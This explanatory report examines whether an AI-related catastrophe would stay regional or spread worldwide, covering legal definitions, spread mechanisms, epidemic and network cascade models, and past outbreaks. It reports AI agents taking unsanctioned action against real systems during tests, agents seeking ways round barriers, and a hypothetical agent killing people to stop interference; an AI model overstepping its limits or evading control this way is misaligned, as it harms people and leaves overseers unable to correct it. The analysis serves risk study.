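# Could an AI catastrophe stay regional, or would it spread worldwide?

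## What does it mean for an AI catastrophe to stay regional?

An AI catastrophe is a large disaster to which artificial intelligence materially contributes. It could be a war that AI systems help to start or fight, an epidemic from a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help, the collapse of a power grid, software that spreads on its own, or the breakdown of a government that has handed its decisions to machines. Such a disaster might do all its damage in one country or reach people on every continent, and its initial severity does not determine how far it spreads. A chemical attack can kill thousands of people in one city without spreading further, while a fault in widely used software that is minor for any one user can stop hospitals in dozens of countries on the same morning.

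A small field of research studies the worst cases. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that the number of documents mentioning "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" grew from around ten a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, with AI among the subjects that receive the most attention. Definitions vary. Global catastrophic risk commonly means the risk that a significant fraction of humanity will die or that well-being will fall significantly worldwide. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or something similarly severe, such as a permanent global collapse. Researchers who want a number often use the death of at least 10% of the people alive, now more than 800 million, as a rough guide to magnitude rather than a sharp boundary.

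### Regional and global

A regional catastrophe is a disaster whose deaths and destruction fall mainly on one country or a group of neighbouring countries, while the rest of the world keeps working and can send help. A global catastrophe severely harms people on most continents. The distinction is where the harm falls, so a regional catastrophe can kill more people than a global one. For example, a disaster that killed 100 million people in a few neighbouring countries but left farms, hospitals and governments running everywhere else would be regional, while one that killed 20 million people across all the inhabited continents would be global.

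*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018, reprinted 2024) builds the same distinction into its method by breaking each scenario into three components: a critical system that fails (food, health, the climate), a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the human failures of prevention and response that let both happen. On this account, a regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe because the failure doesn't spread worldwide.

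Whether a catastrophe counts as regional depends on what one measures. If the measure is deaths, a disaster confined to one city could not reach the threshold of 10% of the world's population, since the largest urban areas hold about 40 million people. But India and China each have more than 1.4 billion, so a disaster that killed six in ten people in either country would pass 10% without crossing a border. The rest of the world would be very unlikely to carry on undisturbed, but the death count alone cannot show whether a catastrophe was regional or global, which is why definitions in the literature add words like "on a global scale".

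If financial losses counted, many disasters would be global, including some that most people abroad would barely notice. Prices, orders and investments connect almost every country, so a disaster that kills people in only one place can cost people money nearly everywhere. Lost income abroad becomes a catastrophe in its own right only when it leads to hunger or to the failure of services that keep people alive.

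A third measure is whether outside help is still available. This comes closest to what matters to people in the disaster area, but it is the hardest to quantify. Help depends on willingness as well as capacity, so a country under blockade may receive nothing even if the rest of the world is unharmed. The definitions above therefore combine where people die with everyone else's capacity to respond.

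### What the laws count

Legislators use far lower numbers than researchers do. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

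- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so harm from a lawful American military operation would not count however many people it killed. The figure of 50 is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

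New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed its definition of the harm it covers, so accounts of that definition from 2025 are out of date. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) dates the original law to 19 December 2025. That law barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that this meant killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or causing $1 billion or more in damage to money or property rights. An amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier article and uses the term "catastrophic risk" instead, with California's figures and list of triggers.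 It also excludes a fall in the value of shares from damage to property, so a stock-market crash alone would not meet the threshold.

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without giving a figure for deaths or financial losses. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's definitions page, it is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build it into their products, to the organisations that use those products. The European Union's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage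 of the Act, gives major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health as examples.

The same article defines two other terms. A "serious incident" can be a single death or serious harm to one person's health. A "widespread infringement" is the only term here that depends on the number of countries. It covers unlawful acts that harm people in at least two member states besides the one where the act began, or that one operator commits at the same time in at least three member states.

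| Definition | People | Money | Test of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common research anchor | Deaths of 10% or more of humanity | None | Harm on a global scale |
| California, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1bn in property | None; a single incident |
| New York, "critical harm" (until March 2026) | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1bn in money or property rights | None |
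| New York, "catastrophic risk" (since March 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1bn in property, not counting share prices | None; a single incident |
| EU, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure; significant impact on the Union market | Propagation at scale across the value chain |
| EU, "serious incident" | One death or case of serious harm to health | Serious harm to property, no figure | None |
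| EU, "widespread infringement" | No figure | None | Three member states |

A disaster in one city could meet most of these definitions. A nerve agent released in a single underground station, made with expert-level help from a model, would pass the American thresholds once it had seriously injured 51 people. So would a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that destroyed a billion dollars' worth of equipment at one refinery. The EU's definition of systemic risk does involve spread, but through products and within a market of 27 countries, so harm that never left Europe could qualify. This isn't a flaw in the laws, which are meant to make developers assess and report dangers early, but it means that a "catastrophic" risk in a developer's compliance documents may be local, regional or global.

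### Five routes to other countries

The mechanisms of spread in the classification by Avin and colleagues include things that copy themselves, travel and communication networks, and the exchange of ideas. It helps to group the disasters AI might contribute to by how the harm gets from one country to another.

*Replication* means spreading by copying. Pathogens and computer worms do this, and so would an AI agent that installed itself on new machines. The harm doesn't weaken with distance because each copy can be as strong as the original, but an outbreak still dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Transport makes outbreaks much worse. Avin and colleagues describe a modern pandemic as a biological replicator coupled to the world's airports.

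In a *cascade*, one part fails and the parts that relied on it fail in turn. For example, a train breaks down at a junction and passengers a hundred miles away miss their connections. They are harmed because something they needed stopped arriving, not because anything harmful travelled to them. A cascade ends where people have a substitute, such as a second rail line or stock in a warehouse.

*Spillover* is loss that reaches a region through trade, money or migration when the hazard itself does not. For example, a frost that kills one country's coffee crop raises the price of coffee in others. Unlike in a cascade, the systems abroad keep working, but with higher prices or less income. The boundary isn't always clear, because if the crop is wheat and its price doubles, families abroad who already spend most of their income on food may go hungry while the shops are still open.

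A *common fault* can cause harm in many places without spreading from one to another. If a carmaker fits the same defective airbag in cars that it sells in thirty countries, drivers in all thirty are at risk from the day they buy. AI makes this route more important. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, observe that companies in the United States and China build the majority of the most capable general-purpose models, and that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities the model gained in training. These systems presumably inherit many of the model's defects too.

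*Repetition* happens when people learn a harmful method and use it again elsewhere, as when a telephone fraud that works in one town turns up in another with different callers. Avin and colleagues identify the growing access of individuals and groups to designs and manufacturing capabilities as one way for danger to spread. American law deals poorly with repetition because it counts single incidents. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules have a mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Ten attacks using the same method in ten countries, with 40 victims each, would total 400 victims without meeting California's threshold.

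Besides these five mechanisms, wind and water can carry dust or poison that does not copy itself, and some events are large enough to affect the whole planet directly. Nuclear war is the obvious example among disasters AI could contribute to, since its smoke could dim the sun over countries that took no part.

It is useful to distinguish the routes because a barrier against one may do nothing against another. A barrier is anything that stops or slows spread, such as a closed border, an automatic disconnection, a spare supplier or a software patch. Closing an airport can delay a virus, but it does nothing about a defect that every country has already installed. A disaster may also spread by several routes at once, as when an epidemic spreads by infection while panic over it ruins exporters in countries with no cases.

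### Three roles for AI

In SB 53, the California legislature found reason for concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and included loss of control among its examples. That suggests AI could contribute to a disaster through malicious use, malfunction or loss of control, and which of these is involved affects how far the harm is likely to spread.

A person can use AI to do harm, relying on a model for skill or speed they lack. How far the disaster spreads then depends largely on the person's aims and the weapon. A government at war with a neighbour may want to confine the damage to that country, whereas a terrorist with a contagious pathogen may not care how far it spreads, or may want it to spread widely. Repeated attacks are a particular worry, because the AI is still available after the first one.

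AI can also cause a catastrophe by malfunctioning, without any ill intent. For example, a model that balances supply on a power grid might misread its sensors and cut off a city. The harm would likely spread abroad by cascade, through whatever depended on the grid, or by common fault, if other grids run on the same model. The American definitions fit this kind of failure poorly. A grid controller that makes an error under its operators' supervision has not helped make a weapon, done anything resembling a crime or evaded control. The EU's "serious incident" does cover it, since that term includes the "malfunctioning of an AI system" and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

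In the remaining role, AI is an agent that acts without authorisation. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two leading developers each published accounts of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. These events were far from a catastrophe, and further still from full loss of control, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, but they show that this role is no longer hypothetical. Unlike a virus or a faulty program, an agent may respond to a barrier by looking for a way round it, so past experience of containing viruses and faults may be a poor guide.

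The roles can mix within a single event. For example, a criminal may use an AI agent as a tool and then lose control of it, and the disaster may continue without them.

### Why an undamaged outside world matters

People in a disaster area depend on help from places the disaster spared. Avin and colleagues note that technology-dependent systems such as food supply and health care keep the human population at its present size, and that severely disrupting them could do more harm than the event that caused the disruption. If these systems fail in one region, other regions can fill the gap for a time by sending grain, medicines, generators and engineers, but no region would have a surplus to send if they failed everywhere at once. The COVID-19 pandemic, which Jehn and colleagues call one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history, was a mild example. In 2020, governments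 that might have donated masks and ventilators needed them at home.

Countries outside a regional disaster can also learn from it. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 was local, but Avin and colleagues treat it as a lesson for everyone. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it, and other countries could look for the same conflict of interest in their own regulators. The usual methods of disaster management, such as recovery and compensation, assume there will be another chance to do better. Avin and colleagues consider those methods inadequate when there is little time to react and no second chance. After a regional disaster, the rest of the world still has that second chance.

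The outside world can also help a ruined region rebuild, since seed stocks, machine tools, technical records and people who know how to use them survive elsewhere. How much it can help depends on the size of the region and on how outsiders behave. If a disaster ruins a region with 5% of the world's population, there are nineteen people outside for each one inside, but if it ruins half the world, there is only one. Neighbours may close their borders to refugees or take advantage of a weakened state, and a government that studies the disaster may learn a destructive method it would like to use.

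## When does a local failure become a global one?

Most local disasters stay local because they run out of people or machines to affect or because somebody stops them. Whether harm reaches other countries by a given route depends on how much of it leaves the original area and how easily it takes hold on arrival. For some kinds of disaster, we can quantify both.

The three-part scheme of Avin and colleagues (a failed system, a mechanism of spread and a failed response) is useful for checking whether the harm in a scenario could spread worldwide, but not for estimating how far it would spread.

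Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the problem by stages instead. Something starts doing damage (the origin), the damage grows to a global scale (the scaling), and in the worst case it reaches everyone (the endgame). People can intervene at each stage. The probability that a hazard ends in extinction is the product p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everybody.

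Whether an AI catastrophe stays regional depends on how likely it is to spread once it starts. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and the chance that it then becomes global is 20%. The overall chance of a global catastrophe is 2%, and the chance of one that stops short of that is 8%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would halve both figures. Halving the chance that a catastrophe becomes global would also cut the global figure to 1%, but it would raise the other to 9%, because some catastrophes that would have spread worldwide would stop earlier.

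How hard it is to reduce g depends on how the damage grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify hazards by how much damage they do before anyone can respond, and by the biggest single jump after that. A *large* risk, such as an asteroid strike, is global from the start, so g is close to 1 and only preparations made in advance can help. A *leverage* risk starts small and grows enormously in a few steps, usually through a system that concentrates power or control, as when a false alarm leads a few officials to launch a nuclear arsenal. There are few chances to step in, but blocking a single step may be enough. A *cascading* risk grows through many moderate steps, which leaves more chances to respond, and an early response can achieve much more than a late one. Their term covers more than failures that spread because one system depends on another, since their typical example is an epidemic.

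Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a scenario in which unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. They call this a leverage risk if a single algorithmic improvement triggers it, but say it could instead be a rapid cascade. The two can be hard to tell apart even after the event. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Johnson and colleagues of "ultrafast" jumps in share prices driven by trading algorithms. Braun and colleagues found in 2018 that a single large order dominated most of these jumps, so those weren't cascades.

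A cascading hazard is harder to contain if it cuts communications or destroys trust, so that people can't cooperate. It is also harder to contain if it goes unnoticed for a long time, like a disease with a long incubation period, or if it spreads faster than institutions can respond. What counts as too fast changes as institutions and their tools improve.

Connections between systems are not enough to show that a failure will spread. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who claims a local AI failure will become global has to identify the dependencies that would carry it and explain why spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures would not stop it. A small fault in a service that many others need can matter more than a large one in an isolated plant. They also describe how containment can fail after a promising start, as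 when a communications outage slows repair crews, which prolongs the outage and slows them further. Feedback can also damp a failure, so it has to be studied system by system. Coordination matters too, because a country may still have its engineers, generators and medicines but be unable to get them to the right place if nobody can communicate or knows who is in charge.

Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual and includes no probabilities. Simple mathematical models can make parts of it more precise.

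### Replication: counting regions instead of people

Even when the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that one case causes, is above 1, an outbreak may die out, because the first few people to catch the disease may happen not to pass it on. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) sets out the standard way to calculate how often this happens. A chain of cases ends only if every branch of it ends, so the chance q that a chain starting from one case dies out satisfies

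q = P(0) + P(1)q + P(2)q² + P(3)q³ + …

where P(k) is the chance that one case infects exactly k other people. The answer is the smallest positive solution.

In a hypothetical disease with R = 2 and a geometric distribution of onward cases, the chance of infecting k people shrinks by a constant factor as k rises. One case in three infects nobody, two in nine infect one person, four in twenty-seven infect two, and so on. If q is the chance that an outbreak started by one case dies out, then q = 1/(3 − 2q). This equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is the answer. Half of all single introductions therefore die out even though the average case infects two people. For any geometric distribution with R above 1, the chance of dying out is 1/R.

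Whether an introduced case starts an epidemic depends on how unevenly people spread the disease. If everyone were equally infectious, so that differences came from luck alone, only about 20% of introductions would die out at R = 2. The figure rises to about 61% with the unevenness that Salje and colleagues estimated from French COVID-19 data before the 2020 lockdown, as quoted in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*. *Modeling the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) also notes that a single introduction is less likely to grow into a huge epidemic when a minority of people cause most of the infections. This protects a country that receives one or two cases but does almost nothing for a country that receives a hundred, since the chance that a hundred separate chains all die out is effectively zero even at 61% each.

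The same reasoning works for whole regions. The regional reproduction number, R*, is the average number of new regions in which one affected region starts an outbreak. Colizza and Vespignani (2008), in *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks*, derived a formula for it by modelling the world as a network of populations linked by travel. Some of the people infected during an outbreak in one population travel while they are infectious, and each of them has a chance of 1 − 1/R of starting an outbreak at the destination. If R* is above 1, the disease can reach a large share of all regions. If R* is below 1, it affects a few and stops.

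Suppose the invented disease infects 10 million people in its home region, and one infected person in 100,000 travels abroad while infectious. If these 100 travellers all go to different regions, about half of them start outbreaks, so R* is about 50. To bring R* below 1 by border measures alone, governments would have to stop more than 98% of these travellers. If the home region instead stops the outbreak after 20,000 infections, the expected number of infectious travellers is 0.2 and R* is 0.1, without any border measures.

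| Infections in the home region | Infectious travellers stopped | Infectious travellers who arrive (average) | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | None | 100 | 50 |
| 10 million | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 10 million | 98% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 million | 99% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 90% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 200,000 | None | 2 | 1 |
| 20,000 | None | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The effects of border measures and control at home multiply. Stopping 90% of infectious travellers falls far short against an outbreak of 10 million, but is enough if the home region also limits the outbreak to 1 million. The assumption that every traveller goes somewhere different makes little difference to the share that must be stopped. If the 100 travellers spread evenly over only 20 regions, R* falls to about 19, since it can't exceed the number of destinations, but governments would still have to stop more than 98% of them.

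An outbreak can still reach other regions when R* is below 1. At 0.5, an outbreak affects two regions on average, including the one where it began. The figure of 0.2 travellers is also an average. Roughly four times in five nobody infectious leaves, and otherwise one person or occasionally more does. *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern* (2007), a longer treatment of the same model, warns against calculations that ignore this and let fractions of an infected person ("nano-individuals") carry a disease across a border. In such calculations, every small outbreak would spread abroad.

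Colizza and Vespignani's full formula, which holds when R is only slightly above 1, is

R* = (R − 1) × [(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩²] × (pNα/μ)

The last bracket is the number of infectious travellers that an average region sends out. It is the product of the rate at which people travel (p), the region's population (N), the share who catch the disease (α) and the average time they stay infectious (1/μ). R − 1 approximates the chance that one of these travellers starts an outbreak. The middle term describes the travel network. In it, k is the number of other regions directly linked to a region, and angle brackets denote averages.

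The middle term is larger when some regions have many more links than others. If every region has 10 links, the term equals 0.9. If nine regions in ten have 5 links and the tenth has 55, the average is still 10, but the term is 3.15, which makes R* 3.5 times as high. Infection reaches the hubs, which then spread it to the other regions. Colizza and Vespignani confirmed the effect in simulations on networks of 10,000 and 100,000 populations. Air routes are also uneven, so it is harder to keep a disease regional than the average number of routes would suggest.

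The formula also gives the minimum amount of travel a disease needs to spread between regions. In an even network where each region has many links, a disease with R = 1.1 can spread if about 60 people, infected or not, leave each region during the time one case stays infectious. At R = 1.2, about 18 are enough. If 5,000 people normally leave in that time, cutting travel tenfold would still leave 500, far more than either minimum. Colizza and Vespignani also found, using realistic figures for transport networks, populations and diseases, that a tenfold reduction in mobility is not enough to keep an epidemic from spreading. They suggest this explains earlier evidence that travel restrictions did little to contain global epidemics, but add that a precise calculation would need a more realistic picture of travel.

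The model assumes that everyone in a region is equally likely to travel, whether or not they are ill, and that travellers have no home to return to. It also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour as the news spreads and that no government learns from the first region's experience. These simplifications probably make the model too pessimistic in some cases, since sick people travel less and a warned country can prepare. But the model also starts with only one affected region, whereas an attacker who releases a pathogen in several airports on the same day has already done much of the spreading.

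The model also assumes that local outbreaks end. *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems* contrasts this with an infection that people can catch repeatedly, which persists in a region once R is above 1 and eventually reaches others, even if the rate of export is low. Software that reinfects cleaned machines would presumably behave similarly, so for persistent threats it is more useful to ask how long a barrier would delay spread than whether it would prevent it.

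*Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) drops another assumption, that highly infectious cases occur independently of one another. If people who infect many others tend to infect people who will do the same, very large outbreaks can happen even when the average R is below 1. Something similar could plausibly happen between regions, because busy hubs mostly connect to other hubs. An average R* slightly below 1 would then not rule out worldwide spread.

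### Cascades: how dependence passes failure on

The failure of a power station can stop other things from working, even though it doesn't copy itself. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) examines why some networks absorb almost every small shock but, rarely, collapse from one that looks no different. In its model, each part of a network fails when the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold.

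Suppose warehouses supply one another, and each stops working once 18% of its partners have stopped. A warehouse with 4 partners fails if it loses one, because that is 25% of them, but a warehouse with 10 partners survives losing one, because that is only 10%. *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains that Watts calls parts that fail when a single neighbour fails "vulnerable" and the rest "stable". A single failure can travel far only if enough vulnerable parts are connected to each other.

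A local failure can become global when each early failure causes more than one other on average, like an infection with a reproduction number above 1. In a randomly linked network where a part fails once 18% of its neighbours have failed, each early failure causes about 1.7 more if parts have 4 links on average, so a cascade can spread through the network. With an average of 8 links, the figure is about 0.3 and the cascade dies out. At this threshold, a single failure can set off a large cascade only when the average is between about 1 and 5.8 links. Below that range, the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread far, and above it most parts have enough partners to survive losing one. Whitney, in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, found a similar upper limit in experiments on finite networks, whereas Watts had derived his for an infinite one.

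The upper limit is reassuring only about small shocks. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that if enough parts fail at the outset, large cascades occur whatever the threshold. A cyberattack that disables a fifth of the warehouses at once would push many parts of a well-connected network past their 18% threshold, although the same network would have absorbed any single failure. *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks* reports Watts's finding that networks are more stable when some parts have many more links than others, but less stable when the thresholds vary.

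*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither can work without the other. When some stations fail, their computers fail too. Losing those stations breaks the power network into fragments, and only stations in the largest fragment keep working. The computers paired with the other stations then shut down, which breaks up the communication network and disables more stations. This continues until no more parts fail or nothing is left.

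A random network whose parts have *a* links on average falls apart when the share of parts that survive the initial damage is below 1/*a*. For two interdependent networks of this kind, the threshold is 2.4554/*a*. With 4 links on average, a single network can lose up to 75% of its parts at random before it falls apart, but the pair can lose only about 39%.

Interdependent networks also collapse more abruptly than single ones. As the damage to a single network increases, its working core shrinks gradually to nothing. In the interdependent pair with 4 links, about 31% of each network still works just before the critical point, and none of it works just past that point. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this sudden collapse as the characteristic vulnerability of interdependent systems. Operators who judge the danger by how much is still running would get little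 warning. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that the number of rounds in the cascade increases sharply near the critical point. If each round takes hours, as it might when backup batteries have to run down, operators could have time to reconnect something.

Uneven networks resist random damage well on their own but do worse when they depend on each other. A hub in one network may rely on a weakly connected partner in the other, and it fails if that partner fails. This result differs from Watts's, but the two are compatible because the models describe different kinds of failure. In Watts's model, a part fails when too many of its neighbours do, while in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, it fails when it loses its partner or is cut off from the main network.

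These models leave out a lot. In Buldyrev and colleagues' basic version, every part depends completely on its partner, so there are no backup generators, no operators who can run a station by hand, and no repairs. The damage is random, whereas an attacker would choose targets. The networks are also infinitely large, and in real, finite networks the sharp critical point becomes a range. A follow-up with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks in which only some parts depend on the other network. It describes how a failure at a single power station can end in a blackout over more than half of the system. Neither Watts nor Buldyrev and colleagues include borders, so their models can show that a system would collapse but not which countries would be affected, which depends on where the links are. Two countries with no power line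 between them could still fail together if the same company's computers control both grids. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that applying Buldyrev and colleagues' result to real infrastructure takes evidence about actual dependencies and protections.

*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) modelled how global risks can trigger one another. The study took 50 risks from a World Economic Forum report, along with the opinions of more than 1,000 experts about which risks influence each other. The researchers searched news, academic articles and websites for the months between 2000 and 2012 in which each risk had materialised, and fitted the model to that record. It matched the record better than a version without links between risks. They also estimated each risk's "contagion potential", the average number of other risks it triggers when it is the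 only one active. Cyberattacks were relatively frequent but had low contagion potential, while failures of global governance were frequent and had high contagion potential. These results are weak evidence about AI, because the links came from expert opinion and the data ended before modern AI systems existed. The model also treats each risk as active or inactive for the whole world, so it can't show whether a failure crossed a border. The results do support the general point that frequent failures are not necessarily the ones that spread.

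### Common faults: one weakness in many places

Sometimes nothing has to travel, because the weakness is already everywhere. Reliability engineers, who have long worried that a safety system and its backup might fail for the same reason, often use the beta-factor model to estimate how likely this is. Suppose each of n regions has a probability q of failing in a given year, and a fraction β of those failures come from a fault that all the regions share. The chance that they all fail is

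P(all fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared fault, which affects every region. The second is the chance that all the regions fail independently.

With ten regions, a 1% chance of failure in each, and no shared faults, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If a tenth of the faults are shared by every region, that chance rises to about 0.1%, which is 10¹⁷ times as high. Each region is as reliable as before, so a regulator who inspected them one at a time would notice no difference. Adding regions doesn't help, since the chance that a hundred regions all fail is still about 0.1%. The only ways to reduce this risk are to make the shared component more reliable or to share less.

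Shared systems can fail everywhere at once, but they are often better than separate ones. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses an image from Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, in which tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Suppose ten regions could either share one excellent AI system, with a 1% chance of a failure that hits all of them, or build ten separate systems that each fail independently 3% of the time. The separate systems would cause three times as many regional failures on average, but the chance of all ten failing would drop from 1% to less than one in a trillion. Which option is better depends on how much worse it is for regions to fail together than at different times. It could be much worse if unaffected regions would otherwise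 be able to rescue the others.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that it has become easier for a local failure to spread, because trade and travel links have grown while diversity has declined in many areas. In the food system, for instance, a few staple grains, companies and countries dominate production. AI may be heading the same way, since most of the leading general-purpose models come from companies in two countries.

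The beta-factor model has serious limitations. The most important is that β is hard to estimate for AI. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from decades of records, but developers replace AI models too often for such records to accumulate. The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared fault hits every region, whereas a real one might affect six regions out of ten because the others had installed a different version or kept a manual alternative. Finally, it doesn't account for timing. A shared defect triggered by a particular date would strike everywhere on the same day. A defect that only appears during an unusual heatwave would probably strike one region first, and the others could fix their systems before their own heatwave arrived, so the catastrophe might stay regional.

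Safeguards can share faults as well. If three safeguards against a spreading failure each fail one time in ten, and they are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if all three need the same communication network, and a crisis has a one-in-twenty chance of taking that network down, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%, fifty times higher. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that knowing what safeguards depend on is more informative than knowing how many there are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a simple example of how to avoid the problem, which is not to store the plan for a power cut on a computer.

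## Could an engineered outbreak be held within one region?

An engineered outbreak starts when someone releases, deliberately or by accident, a pathogen that people have altered or built. No such outbreak is known to have killed on a large scale, so most of the evidence about whether one would stay regional comes from natural diseases. Some of those diseases stopped after reaching a few countries, and others reached almost every country. The difference depended partly on how quickly governments acted and partly on traits of the disease.

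### The traits that matter

The reproduction number R determines how much transmission people have to prevent. An outbreak with R = 3 shrinks only if they prevent more than two-thirds of the infections that would otherwise happen. R0 is the value of R at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune and nobody has reacted.

How easily people can prevent those infections depends on when patients become infectious. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, modelled the two oldest measures against epidemics, which are isolating the sick and tracing their contacts. Both depend on somebody noticing symptoms. If θ is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without any, and health workers isolate a share ε of patients as soon as they fall ill, the reproduction number becomes

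R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

The patients whom nobody isolates go on infecting people as before, and the isolated ones have already caused a share θ of their infections. Even perfect isolation works only if θ is below 1/R0, which means that each patient must infect fewer than one person before falling ill. For a disease with R0 = 3, the formula gives these reproduction numbers:

| Spread before or without symptoms | All patients isolated | 90% isolated | 75% isolated |
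|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

All three diseases in the table are equally contagious, but hospitals could stop the first one even if they missed a quarter of the patients, while no amount of isolation would stop the third. Tracing contacts can help, since health workers then reach some people before they become infectious. But in the simulations in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (2020), health workers had to trace more than 70% of contacts to control most outbreaks at R0 = 2.5, and more than 90% at R0 = 3.5.

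The time available to do any of this depends on the interval between one case and the cases it causes. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time as roughly 0.69 × interval/(R0 − 1). If R0 is 2 and the interval is 3 days, cases double about every 2 days, and one case grows to about 22,000 in a month. If the interval is 15 days, cases double about every 10 days, and one case grows to about seven. Contact tracers could keep up with the slower disease but not the faster one.

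However, variation in infectiousness between patients makes an outbreak more likely to die out by chance. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) found large variation in several dangerous diseases, which also makes the outbreaks that do take hold more explosive. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggests that about 10% of cases caused 80% of the infections. With that much variation and an R0 of 2.5, about 86% of single introductions die out by chance, but this protection disappears once many infected people arrive.

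### Outbreaks that stopped and outbreaks that did not

SARS, a coronavirus disease that emerged in southern China in late 2002, spread beyond its home region. An infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel in February 2003, and other guests carried the virus to Singapore, Toronto and Hanoi. But the outbreak was over by the summer of 2003, and WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* puts the final toll at 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. It could be stopped because patients were most infectious several days after they fell ill. Fraser and colleagues report that the amount of virus in patients peaked between 5 and 10 days after symptoms began, and they estimate that less than 11% of transmission happened before symptoms. Hospitals therefore had several days to isolate a patient before the most infectious period. Some of that time was lost in Hong Kong, where people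 were often ill for two days or more before admission, but the delays shortened as the outbreak went on.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 caused about 28,600 recorded cases and 11,300 deaths. Nearly all were in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, so the epidemic was regional by any reasonable definition. Ebola should be controllable because it spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are visibly ill or dead, and about two weeks usually pass between one case and the next. When the virus reached Nigeria, health workers traced contacts and ended the outbreak after 20 cases. But the three worst-hit countries had few doctors and recognised the disease late, and it spread there for two years.

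For influenza, by contrast, Fraser and colleagues estimate that 30% to 50% of transmission happens before symptoms. The incubation period is about two days, which leaves hardly any time to trace contacts. In April 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a new strain in Mexico an international emergency, and within seven weeks more than 70 countries had confirmed cases. The strain was mild by the standards of earlier pandemics, but estimates of deaths in its first year range from about 150,000 to 575,000.

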